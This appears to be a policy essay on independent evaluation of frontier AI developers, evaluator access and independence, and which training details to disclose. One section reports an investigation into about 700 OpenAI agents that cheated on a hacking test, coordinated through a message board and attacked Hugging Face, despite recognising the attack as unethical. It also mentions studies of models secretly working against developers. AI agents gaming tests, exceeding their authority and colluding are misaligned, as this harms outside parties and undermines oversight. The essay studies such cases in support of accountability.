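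On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary and doesn't explain how to conduct the reviews, so a company could comply by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow task.

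Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They want control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argue that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic's first choice, Faculty, seems to fail that condition. Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation.

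In October Reuters reported that, as recently as the 5th, Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. By 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators appeared to have shifted.

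Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

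These replies contradict less of the Reuters story than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a right of approval over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports, but a company with a right to redact can still remove the one fact a conclusion depends on. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

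The dispute also involved OpenAI's staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that the company had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened staff will tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the firings.

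### What the companies had granted by December

Anthropic came closer to meeting its pledge in October, when it gave METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that METR's team of six could review only a small part of the company's work.

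OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
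| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the task, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes this list from OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI has kept much of this material from the public since GPT-4.

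This access is still less than Altman promised. Transluce, a non-profit, states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. Even Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

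In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots as a voluntary step with credible partners but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious omission because outsiders have hardly any other way to find out. The pilots are also short. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks, from early December 2026 into January 2027.

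### Six days inside OpenAI

An earlier investigation provides the most detailed evidence of how such an arrangement works. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both safety non-profits. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models to do the analysis.

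OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. The investigators asked how OpenAI had put the data together, and it invited them back for two more days. When they noted in their second draft that the data were still incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts.

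The extra data corrected a basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in a joint project. On their last visit they learned that it was a name, usually for an agent that had directed hundreds of others.

They also checked how complete the final data were. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board the agents had used and looked for the action that had written each one. They estimate that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of it because most have small gaps. Other evaluators could use the same method whenever a developer chooses what to hand over, provided they have a second record to compare it with.

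The investigators also faced other limits. They could speak to researchers and request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated. The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5% or so of the attackers. The investigators didn't catch it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

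OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some quantities and parts of some agents' names. The private version had over 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. This omission matters most for safety elsewhere, because other developers would need such context to judge whether their own training could produce similar behaviour. The investigators state on the first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

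After feedback from OpenAI, the investigators also made corrections to the report and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admit that this affected their judgement when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

They nevertheless stand by their substantive claims. They had over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and they found its staff forthcoming with answers and further data. The report is also unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes agents joining an attack that they recognised as unethical. The investigators are therefore unlikely to have suppressed a major finding. Their choices of emphasis are harder to judge, because readers can't compare the published version with the private one.

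The investigators agreed not to study OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. These exclusions may have mattered more than what OpenAI removed. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is right, an accurate account of one incident left the public with much too narrow a picture. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as America's transport accident board, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents.

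### Captured and silenced intermediaries

An intermediary is useful only if it is willing and able to report bad news. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Even without a threat from the developer, they can see that a harsh report may end that access. Money can also discourage harsh reports. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles a contractor's more than an auditor's.

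A contract can also stop even a fully independent evaluator from publishing. Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but can't publish the results. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was also internal, so under the same terms, Wijk and colleagues could not have told the public what it did. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can put pressure on the company, but it is part of OpenAI's governing structure.

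As a partial remedy, the assessors have negotiated the right to describe the restrictions placed on them. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot. Readers still won't have the missing fact, but they'll know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters.

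Regular reviews would make it harder for a developer to choose when it is inspected. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each developer a private report, the developers approved which non-public facts it could use, and METR then published a joint account. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model.

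### Minimal, substantial and comprehensive access

"Access" can mean anything from a week of querying a model to months of reading a company's records. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, then combines the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
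|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: sending queries and reading the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: all internals, with permission to fine-tune | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

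The information can include training data, settings, internal test results and details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that more of it makes an evaluator less likely to miss a dangerous ability, or to report one that isn't there. For example, an evaluator who doesn't know the training data was filtered may misread a poor score in biology.

Deeper access also reveals more about how the developer made the model. An evaluator may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. An evaluator who works with several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with precautions from other industries, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Those measures are better at protecting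 documents than ideas an evaluator can remember.

The levels pair deeper access to the model with more information, but an evaluator may have one without the other. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which is less access than AL1, yet they learned a great deal from its transcripts. An auditor checking a compute figure would need only the developer's records, not the model.

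The time evaluators get also matters. Apollo and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, far less than the six weeks at OpenAI. The longest assessments in the classification exceed 20 working days.

### Public disclosure alongside confidential channels

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argues for both publication and confidential access for auditors and regulators. Under its principle of "trust but verify", companies would publish information to clear standards, and outside evaluators would check it. Whistleblowers and evaluators would have legal protection.

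Published claims, outside evaluators and employees can make up for one another's weaknesses. A published claim commits the developer to something an evaluator can test, and an evaluator can examine evidence that the developer has good reason not to publish. Employees may know of a problem that the developer hasn't disclosed and the evaluator hasn't thought to look for. The events at OpenAI support this, since evaluators there depend on staff who can't speak freely.

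Bommasani and colleagues also expect public information to improve competition and help consumers and future policymakers make better decisions, which a confidential report can't do. The areas where they find too little information include how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, their tests before release and the effects of their products. Training compute is not on that list. They discuss it mainly as a threshold for deciding which developers a rule covers, and call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary.

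### Proving a compute claim without showing the evidence

In principle, cryptography could reduce the need to trust an auditor. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to show that a training run took fewer than 10^26 operations while hiding the data and the architecture. A hardware alternative is the secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program on both parties' secrets and releases only the result.

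Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for the training of small neural networks in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Secure computation has also worked for testing models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which it took just over a minute. Secure testing can protect the evaluator as well as the developer, which is the main subject of *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). An evaluator has reason to hide its questions, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them.

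No developer appears to have used either method to prove how much compute a frontier training run took. Such a run occupies thousands of chips for months. Charnock and colleagues conclude that these tools must become more efficient at large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for example, still require all parties to be online at once.

Even if proofs could be generated faster, a proof about one run wouldn't show that the developer did no other relevant computation, such as training a teacher model on different chips. Tamper-proof counters on the chips could help, but only if they covered every chip the developer used, including rented ones. They would also count operations without showing what the operations were for. A proof also doesn't settle what belongs in the total, so a developer could truthfully prove one number that includes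 recomputation or a lower one that doesn't. For now, an auditor can check more of this by reading the accounts and training logs than by verifying a proof.

### Delays and ranges

Delay suits information that quickly loses its value to rivals. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by only months, so a figure published after a year would usually describe a model that others had already matched. But people may have to make decisions before the figure is published. When investors sold Nvidia's shares in January 2025, they confused the training cost of DeepSeek's R1 with that of V3. DeepSeek did not publish R1's cost until September, almost eight months later.

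A developer that can choose the length of the delay will tend to wait until the figure is no longer embarrassing. A fixed date prevents this. Tying publication to an event, such as a rival's release of a comparable model, would be better still, with a year as the maximum delay. OpenAI's principles allow time for fixing problems, and a short delay keeps attackers from learning of a flaw while the company is still repairing it. That time needs a similar limit, because otherwise the company could hold back the report indefinitely.

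A range conceals little that was secret if outsiders already have a good estimate. If a developer reported only that its compute lay within a range whose top was ten times its bottom, that range would be about as wide as the margin on Epoch's best outside estimates. It would add little to those estimates, but a great deal to a much vaguer one, such as the estimate for GPT-4.

A range may also span a legal threshold. Regulators could avoid this by setting the same ranges for every company, with boundaries at the thresholds. This would also stop developers from picking a range that makes their model look smaller, but it would work only until a law changed or two jurisdictions chose different thresholds.

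### One training run reported in four ways

Suppose a developer finishes a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its largest run a year earlier used a publicly known 4 × 10^25 FLOP. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, the new run takes about 110 million GPU-hours, or $220 million at $2 an hour. The developer could publish a range of 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator with no other source wants to know whether the run exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

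| What the developer does | What a rival learns | What a regulator learns | What a forecaster learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the exact figure at once | A similar run costs about $220 million | The run is over the threshold, if the figure is true | Compute grew fourfold in a year |
| Publishes the range at once | A similar run costs between about $40 million and $420 million | The run could be on either side | Compute changed by a factor of between 0.75 and 7.5 |
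| Publishes the exact figure after 12 months | The cost of a model it has probably matched by then | The run was over the threshold a year ago | Compute had grown fourfold by the previous year |
| Shows its records to an auditor, who publishes only that the run exceeded 10^26 | A similar run costs at least $140 million | The run is over the threshold, and the auditor can supply the checked figure in confidence | Compute grew at least 2.5-fold |

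Even with the exact figure, a rival learns only how much compute was used, not the method. A forecaster's errors grow when projecting ahead. If the growth rate continues, the exact figure implies a run of 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP next year. The range implies anything from about 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^27, which is too wide to be useful.

A forecaster with a delayed figure has a precise number but must guess what has happened since. If growth slowed from fourfold to twofold during the missing year, a forecaster who assumed the old rate would put the latest run at 6.4 × 10^26 when it was 3.2 × 10^26.

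The auditor's report serves the regulator best because it is the only form of disclosure in which someone has checked the number. Adding that compute had grown threefold to fivefold would make the report more useful to the forecaster, but a rival who knew last year's figure could then work out that the new run took 1.2 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost roughly $170 million to $280 million. When a disclosure covers a single developer, any detail that helps the forecaster gives the rival just as much information.

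An auditor with access to several developers could publish the combined growth of their largest training runs. This would help forecasters predict the industry's progress without showing rivals which company had expanded. METR already collects information from several developers on the pace of progress for its joint risk report, so it would mainly need their permission to add compute figures.

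## Which training details are hazardous and which serve accountability

Sharing details only with auditors, delaying publication and giving ranges instead of exact figures all take effort, so developers should reserve these measures for details that would do harm if published. To identify those details, we need to ask how each one could cause harm, and whether publishing it would help the people who could prevent that harm more than the people who could cause it.

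### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Some hazards depend on the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or just from the knowledge that something is possible, because a well-prepared developer can work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even from public information. Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods to search through, and experts who discuss the most dangerous ones shorten the search.

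The complete code and settings of a reinforcement learning run would be a data hazard. OpenAI's announcement of o1 conveyed little more than an idea, but rivals could act on it. A developer that listed the published training methods it feared most would create an attention hazard. Bostrom adds that competitors can imitate a firm's processes and organisation, which may be unwritten, like the know-how scientists take to a new employer.

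Bostrom also distinguishes information that strengthens an enemy from information that strengthens a competitor who intends no harm. A company has reason to fear both, but the public has less reason to mind a competitor catching up. Catching up matters for safety mainly if the competitor is more careless, or if the leader was using its lead to take precautions.

Secrecy can make some hazards worse. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. When partial information causes harm, Bostrom suggests that the best response may be to provide more. For example, people misread DeepSeek-V3's training cost because they lacked comparable figures. Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious each hazard is, so his list helps a developer think of what could go wrong with a disclosure but not decide whether to make it.

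### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing research helps people misuse it more than it helps others prevent misuse. Attackers gain little from publication if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or obtained it from one another, or if they lack the money, equipment or skill to apply it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it.

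A simple formula illustrates this for companies that can use a method:

months saved = months to discover the method − months to apply a published version

Suppose a leading company would need three months to discover a method itself, or one month to apply a published version. Publication would save it two months. A well-funded follower that would need 12 months to discover the method, or three to apply the published version, would save nine. A small group without enough chips would save nothing until it could get them. This example is invented, but it shows why the strongest rival doesn't always gain the most from publication.

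Who benefits from a release also depends on what the developer releases. A scientific insight is most useful to skilled researchers who had nearly reached it themselves, while code helps less skilled groups, and model weights help those who can't afford the training.

Defenders gain from publication if it alerts them to a danger they didn't know about or helps them find a defence. The defence must also work and be cheap enough for people to adopt.

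Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They reject the common argument that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing, since every group could say this.

### Why software-security norms may not fit AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the case for openness in security to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make attacks harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it gives designers a false sense of security and stops outsiders from finding mistakes. People who do find a flaw in software usually warn its maker before they tell the public.

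In 2019, AI researchers used arguments for disclosing software flaws to criticise OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the weights of GPT-2, a language model that could have mass-produced fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments apply to AI. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, for example. People can't stop recognising one another by voice, and software that detected fake voices might require surveillance of ordinary calls. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors.

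Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth and public accountability, and say their analysis should be only one part of a decision.

Their objection is weak when applied to the software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, since the software's makers could fix them. It is stronger for the model's training method, because no software update can stop a rival from building a similar model.

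Kerckhoffs's principle gives only limited support for publishing training recipes. A good cipher can have a public design because its security depends on a small secret key that the owner can change. A training recipe has no such key, and the recipe itself is what a rival wants. The principle is more useful for judging safeguards against misuse. Developers shouldn't rely on a safeguard that works only while its design is secret.

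### Five questions to ask of a training detail

The two frameworks, together with the models of a technology race, suggest five questions.

1. How much time or compute would a capable rival save? The answer depends on how long the rival would take to discover the detail and whether it could use it.
2. Can outsiders already infer it? If rivals can, secrecy mostly keeps it from people with less expertise.
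3. Does it show rivals that something is feasible, or that the race is close? Even a fact that contains no method can change what they attempt.
4. Who needs it, and for what decision? This brings in the accountability that Shevlane and Dafoe leave out.
5. Would a coarse, late or confidential version serve? A developer can often meet the need without publishing the exact detail at once.

The table applies these questions to 13 details of a new frontier model. E marks an entry with some support from a case or study, and J marks a judgement. A reinforcement learning environment is a set of practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. A scaling result describes how performance changes with compute or data.

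| Detail | Saving for a capable rival | Can outsiders infer it? | Signal to rivals | Who needs it, and for what | Version that would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Low (E) | Roughly (E) | Some (J) | Regulators, to apply thresholds; forecasters, to follow trends (E) | Exact for regulators, order of magnitude for the public (J) |
| Cost | Low (J) | Roughly (E) | Strong if surprising (E) | Investors and legislators, to judge who can compete (J) | A range, with a list of what it includes (J) |
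| Training dates | Low (J) | Partly (J) | Strong before a run (J) | Officials and testers, to prepare (J) | Confidential before the run, public after release (J) |
| Hardware | Low (J) | Roughly (E) | Some (J) | Auditors, to find unreported runs (J) | Public ranges, with locations kept confidential (J) |
| Parameter and token counts | Low (J) | Roughly (E) | Weak (J) | Regulators, to check the compute total (E) | Exact for regulators, broad bands for others (J) |
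| Data sources | Medium (J) | Hardly (E) | Weak (J) | Authors and auditors, to find misused or illegal material (E) | Public categories, searches for particular works, full access for auditors (J) |
| Data filtering | Low for a summary, high for the full method (J) | Partly (E) | Weak (J) | Evaluators, to interpret test scores (E) | A short public statement (J) |
| Architecture | Medium (J) | Partly (E) | Some (J) | Evaluators, occasionally (J) | A general description (J) |
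| Optimisation recipes | High for small developers, lower at the frontier (E) | Hardly (J) | Some (J) | Few outsiders (J) | Confidential inspection if a risk depends on them (J) |
| RL environments | High (J) | Hardly (J) | Some, by revealing target skills (J) | Evaluators, to see whether training rewards cheating (J) | Confidential inspection, with public categories (J) |
| Scaling results | Medium (J) | Partly, through small trials (J) | Strong (E) | Forecasters and officials, to anticipate new models (J) | Broad trends, without the fitted constants (J) |
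| Safety-training methods | Low to high (J) | Partly (J) | Weak (J) | Other developers, to adopt them; evaluators, to test them (J) | Public, unless they also raise capability (J) |
| Exposure of chains of thought to graders | Low (J) | No (J) | Weak (J) | Anyone who treats the model's reasoning as evidence of safety (J) | A public statement that an auditor has checked (J) |

The split rating for optimisation recipes comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad test called MMLU-Pro:

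ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + effect of compute + effect of release period + effect of developer + remainder

The release period reflects progress that all developers share, and the developer's effect reflects what one company does better than others with the same compute. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Publishing a training recipe should therefore help groups with few chips more than a leading company.

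The 61-fold gap probably overstates what a recipe is worth. Microsoft is at its upper end, and it trained its small Phi-4 model partly on text written by other models. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from parameters and training tokens, which leaves out the compute used to generate that text. Their data also end before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning.

Many insights take little compute to test once someone has thought of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Limiting researchers to eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of these innovations. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in 28 hours. When an innovation takes this little compute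 to test, publishing the idea removes most of the difficulty. But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, and failed attempts may have used far more compute. He also excluded reinforcement learning and the unpublished methods of closed developers.

Outsiders can hardly infer a model's data sources, because it may have memorised a text without reproducing it. Shen and colleagues describe searches for particular works. These could help evaluators as well as authors, by showing whether the model had trained on test questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap, so readers can't tell how much it inflates the published scores.

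### An order-of-magnitude compute figure

Suppose a developer announces that its new model took between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that compute would cost $140 million to $1.4 billion, an estimate that would help a rival plan a budget.

The rival might also learn that a better method exists. Suppose the developer discloses only that it used between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If the rival had used 2 × 10^27 FLOP on an equally good model, the developer must have been between two and 20 times as efficient, and the rival would have good reason to find out why. If the rival had used 5 × 10^26, it couldn't tell which of them was more efficient. Twentyfold differences in efficiency do occur. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, after controlling for developer and release period. So a coarse compute figure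 is most informative to rivals when it is surprisingly low.

A rival that trains similar models can probably already guess the figure's order of magnitude, while journalists and legislators may have only a vague outside estimate. Rivals would learn little from the figure about how close the race is, unless the developer announces it before release, when rivals cannot yet test the model.

The public can follow the growth of the largest training runs over several years from order-of-magnitude compute figures, but regulators need more exact totals to apply a threshold. Under the EU Code of Practice's *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office can already obtain training compute to two significant figures, while national authorities can obtain only the order of magnitude. Businesses that build products on the model don't receive the compute figure.

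The case for publishing the order of magnitude is strong, provided the developer says what the total includes.

### A complete reinforcement learning recipe

A complete training recipe would contain the starting model, the practice tasks, the code that grades them, the reward formula, the algorithm and its settings, and the order of the stages. It might also list the approaches that failed.

The recipe could save a capable rival a great deal of money. Suppose the final run cost $50 million. If that was 10 to 23% of the compute spending behind the model, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, the total was about $220 million to $500 million. In theory, the rival could avoid $170 million to $450 million of that. The real saving would be smaller, because those percentages cover all of a company's research and the rival would have to adapt the recipe to its own model.

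The quick small-scale replication in Hong Kong after DeepSeek-R1's release suggests that a published training recipe saves other developers effort, but it doesn't show how much. Without the recipe, outsiders would struggle to reconstruct the practice tasks and settings from a finished model's answers, even if they acquired some of its abilities by distillation.

The recipe would also show rivals which skills the developer considered worth training. But if the developer has already announced that the method works, rivals have most of the evidence that it is feasible.

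Evaluators need only the training details about rewards and graders. They seldom need the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The European form recommends about 400 words on the training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for. That is enough to describe the rewards without supplying the code.

The developer should publish a short description of the rewards and give an evaluator confidential access to the training recipe, because the evaluator may still have to inspect the code to confirm the description. It should keep the rest private at least until its rivals have something equivalent. This is a judgement, because nobody knows how much harm DeepSeek did by publishing much of R1's method.

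### Facts that rivals want and evaluators need

The rewards and the learning rate are easy to separate, but sometimes the detail that rivals want also explains the danger. Suppose a developer lets a model practise for days at a time in a simulated office, and the model becomes much better at long tasks but also starts to hide its mistakes. Other developers need a warning before they try the same thing, but a full warning would tell them how to get the improvement.

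*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes who should receive which information from AI developers. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about risks and safeguards, but only governments would receive descriptions of current and planned training runs, including architecture, compute, data filtering and reward functions. Kolt and colleagues admit that these categories overlap. A technique that makes a model behave as intended can be both a safeguard and a capability, and they don't settle who should learn of it.

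Their proposal also withholds reward functions from independent experts, some of whom are better qualified than most officials to recognise a reward that encourages deception. Developers would receive safety information only if they contributed their own. This would give them a reason to take part, but the careless developers who most need the information may still stay out.

In the simulated office example, the developer could first warn others that long unsupervised practice had led a model to hide mistakes, without describing the tasks or settings. If others needed to know the method to avoid the danger, the safest developers to tell would be those about to discover it anyway, since they would gain the least capability and might soon repeat the mistake. But they are also the developer's closest competitors, so it has little commercial reason to tell them. A regulator that received the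 full account could pass on the warning.

### Harmless facts that are revealing together

Rating details one at a time misses what people can learn by combining them. For example, the European form gives national authorities only the order of magnitude of training compute, but gives them the energy used to two significant figures.

Suppose a developer reports training compute only to the order of magnitude, 10^25 FLOP, along with 53,000 megawatt-hours of energy and 3 × 10^13 training tokens. An official who correctly guesses that the developer used H100s can assume that each drew about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. Dividing the energy by that figure gives 38 million chip-hours. At 30 to 50% utilisation, the run took between 4.1 and 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a much narrower range than the tenfold one the reporting form was meant to provide.

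The official can then divide the compute figure by six and by the number of tokens to estimate the active parameters. This gives about 300 billion, with a range of roughly 190 to 450 billion because the token count is rounded and the utilisation is uncertain. For a model that uses all its parameters for every token, that range is only slightly narrower than the form's band of 100 to 500 billion. Combining facts therefore undoes the rounding of the compute figure but barely narrows the estimate of the parameter count.

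The harm here is small because the officials must keep the information confidential. If a developer published the same facts, rivals could make the same calculation. Developers should therefore review each new disclosure alongside everything already public, including leaks, and round related figures to a similar degree.

Developers can use the same reasoning as an excuse for withholding everything, since any fact might be revealing when combined with another. A developer that makes this argument should have to show a regulator which facts it means and what they reveal together.

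### How the recipient and the race change the ratings

A training detail that would be hazardous to publish may be safe to share with one competent regulator. Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have good information security, technical skill, the power to act and enough independence to act impartially. Few agencies are likely to be strong in all four. If an agency with poor security receives an RL recipe, a hostile state could obtain it.

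The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If one authority in each of the EU's 27 countries had a full copy, and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 24%. This is a good reason to give most authorities coarser figures than the AI Office receives, even if all of them are trustworthy.

The Code of Practice's *Transparency Chapter* limits the risk further. Developers give these details to authorities only when the AI Office asks, and only as far as the Office's task requires. Developers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model goes on the market, so an authority could check a claim long after the details had stopped being useful to rivals.

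The effect of saving rivals time depends on how far behind they are. In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. If its nearest rival is 24 months behind and publication saves that rival nine months, the remaining lead of 15 months is still long enough. If the rival is four months behind, the lead is already too short, and publication makes the situation somewhat worse. Publication matters most when the rival is about ten months behind, because it cuts the lead to one month, which is too little for the safety work. A method's hazard rating should therefore be higher when the lead is only a little longer than the precautions require, provided the leader would use the time for them.

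By contrast, facts that reveal a developer's position do the most harm in the race models when rivals are close and luck rarely decides the winner. Both kinds of hazard fall as a model ages, so the table's ratings would be too strict for a model that several rivals have surpassed.

### What defenders of secrecy and openness would dispute

A developer can't take back a fact once it is public, so a defender of secrecy would object to treating the table's many judgements as grounds for publication. That argument is strongest for optimisation recipes, RL environments and scaling results. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets, and that security for such secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. Barnett's results support the concern, since chip controls would not have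 stopped researchers from testing many valuable ideas.

The defender might also raise the hazard rating for compute. A rival can infer from a surprisingly low figure that a better method exists, and the developer may promise to publish the figure before knowing that it will surprise people. Publishing only the order of magnitude reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

A defender of openness would object that asking who needs a detail assumes someone can list the needs in advance. The researchers who found abuse images in LAION-5B, for example, could do so only because they had access to the dataset. Hall and colleagues similarly argue for inviting many people to look for weaknesses. Bostrom himself notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. On this view, confidential access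 for a few approved assessors is a poor substitute for publication, especially if the developer chooses them.

Known thefts support the view that secrecy hinders overseers more than rivals. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), at least two frontier companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen, and there are probably many similar cases that aren't public. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. A method that one state has stolen may still be unknown to hundreds of less capable groups, and publication would give it to all of them.

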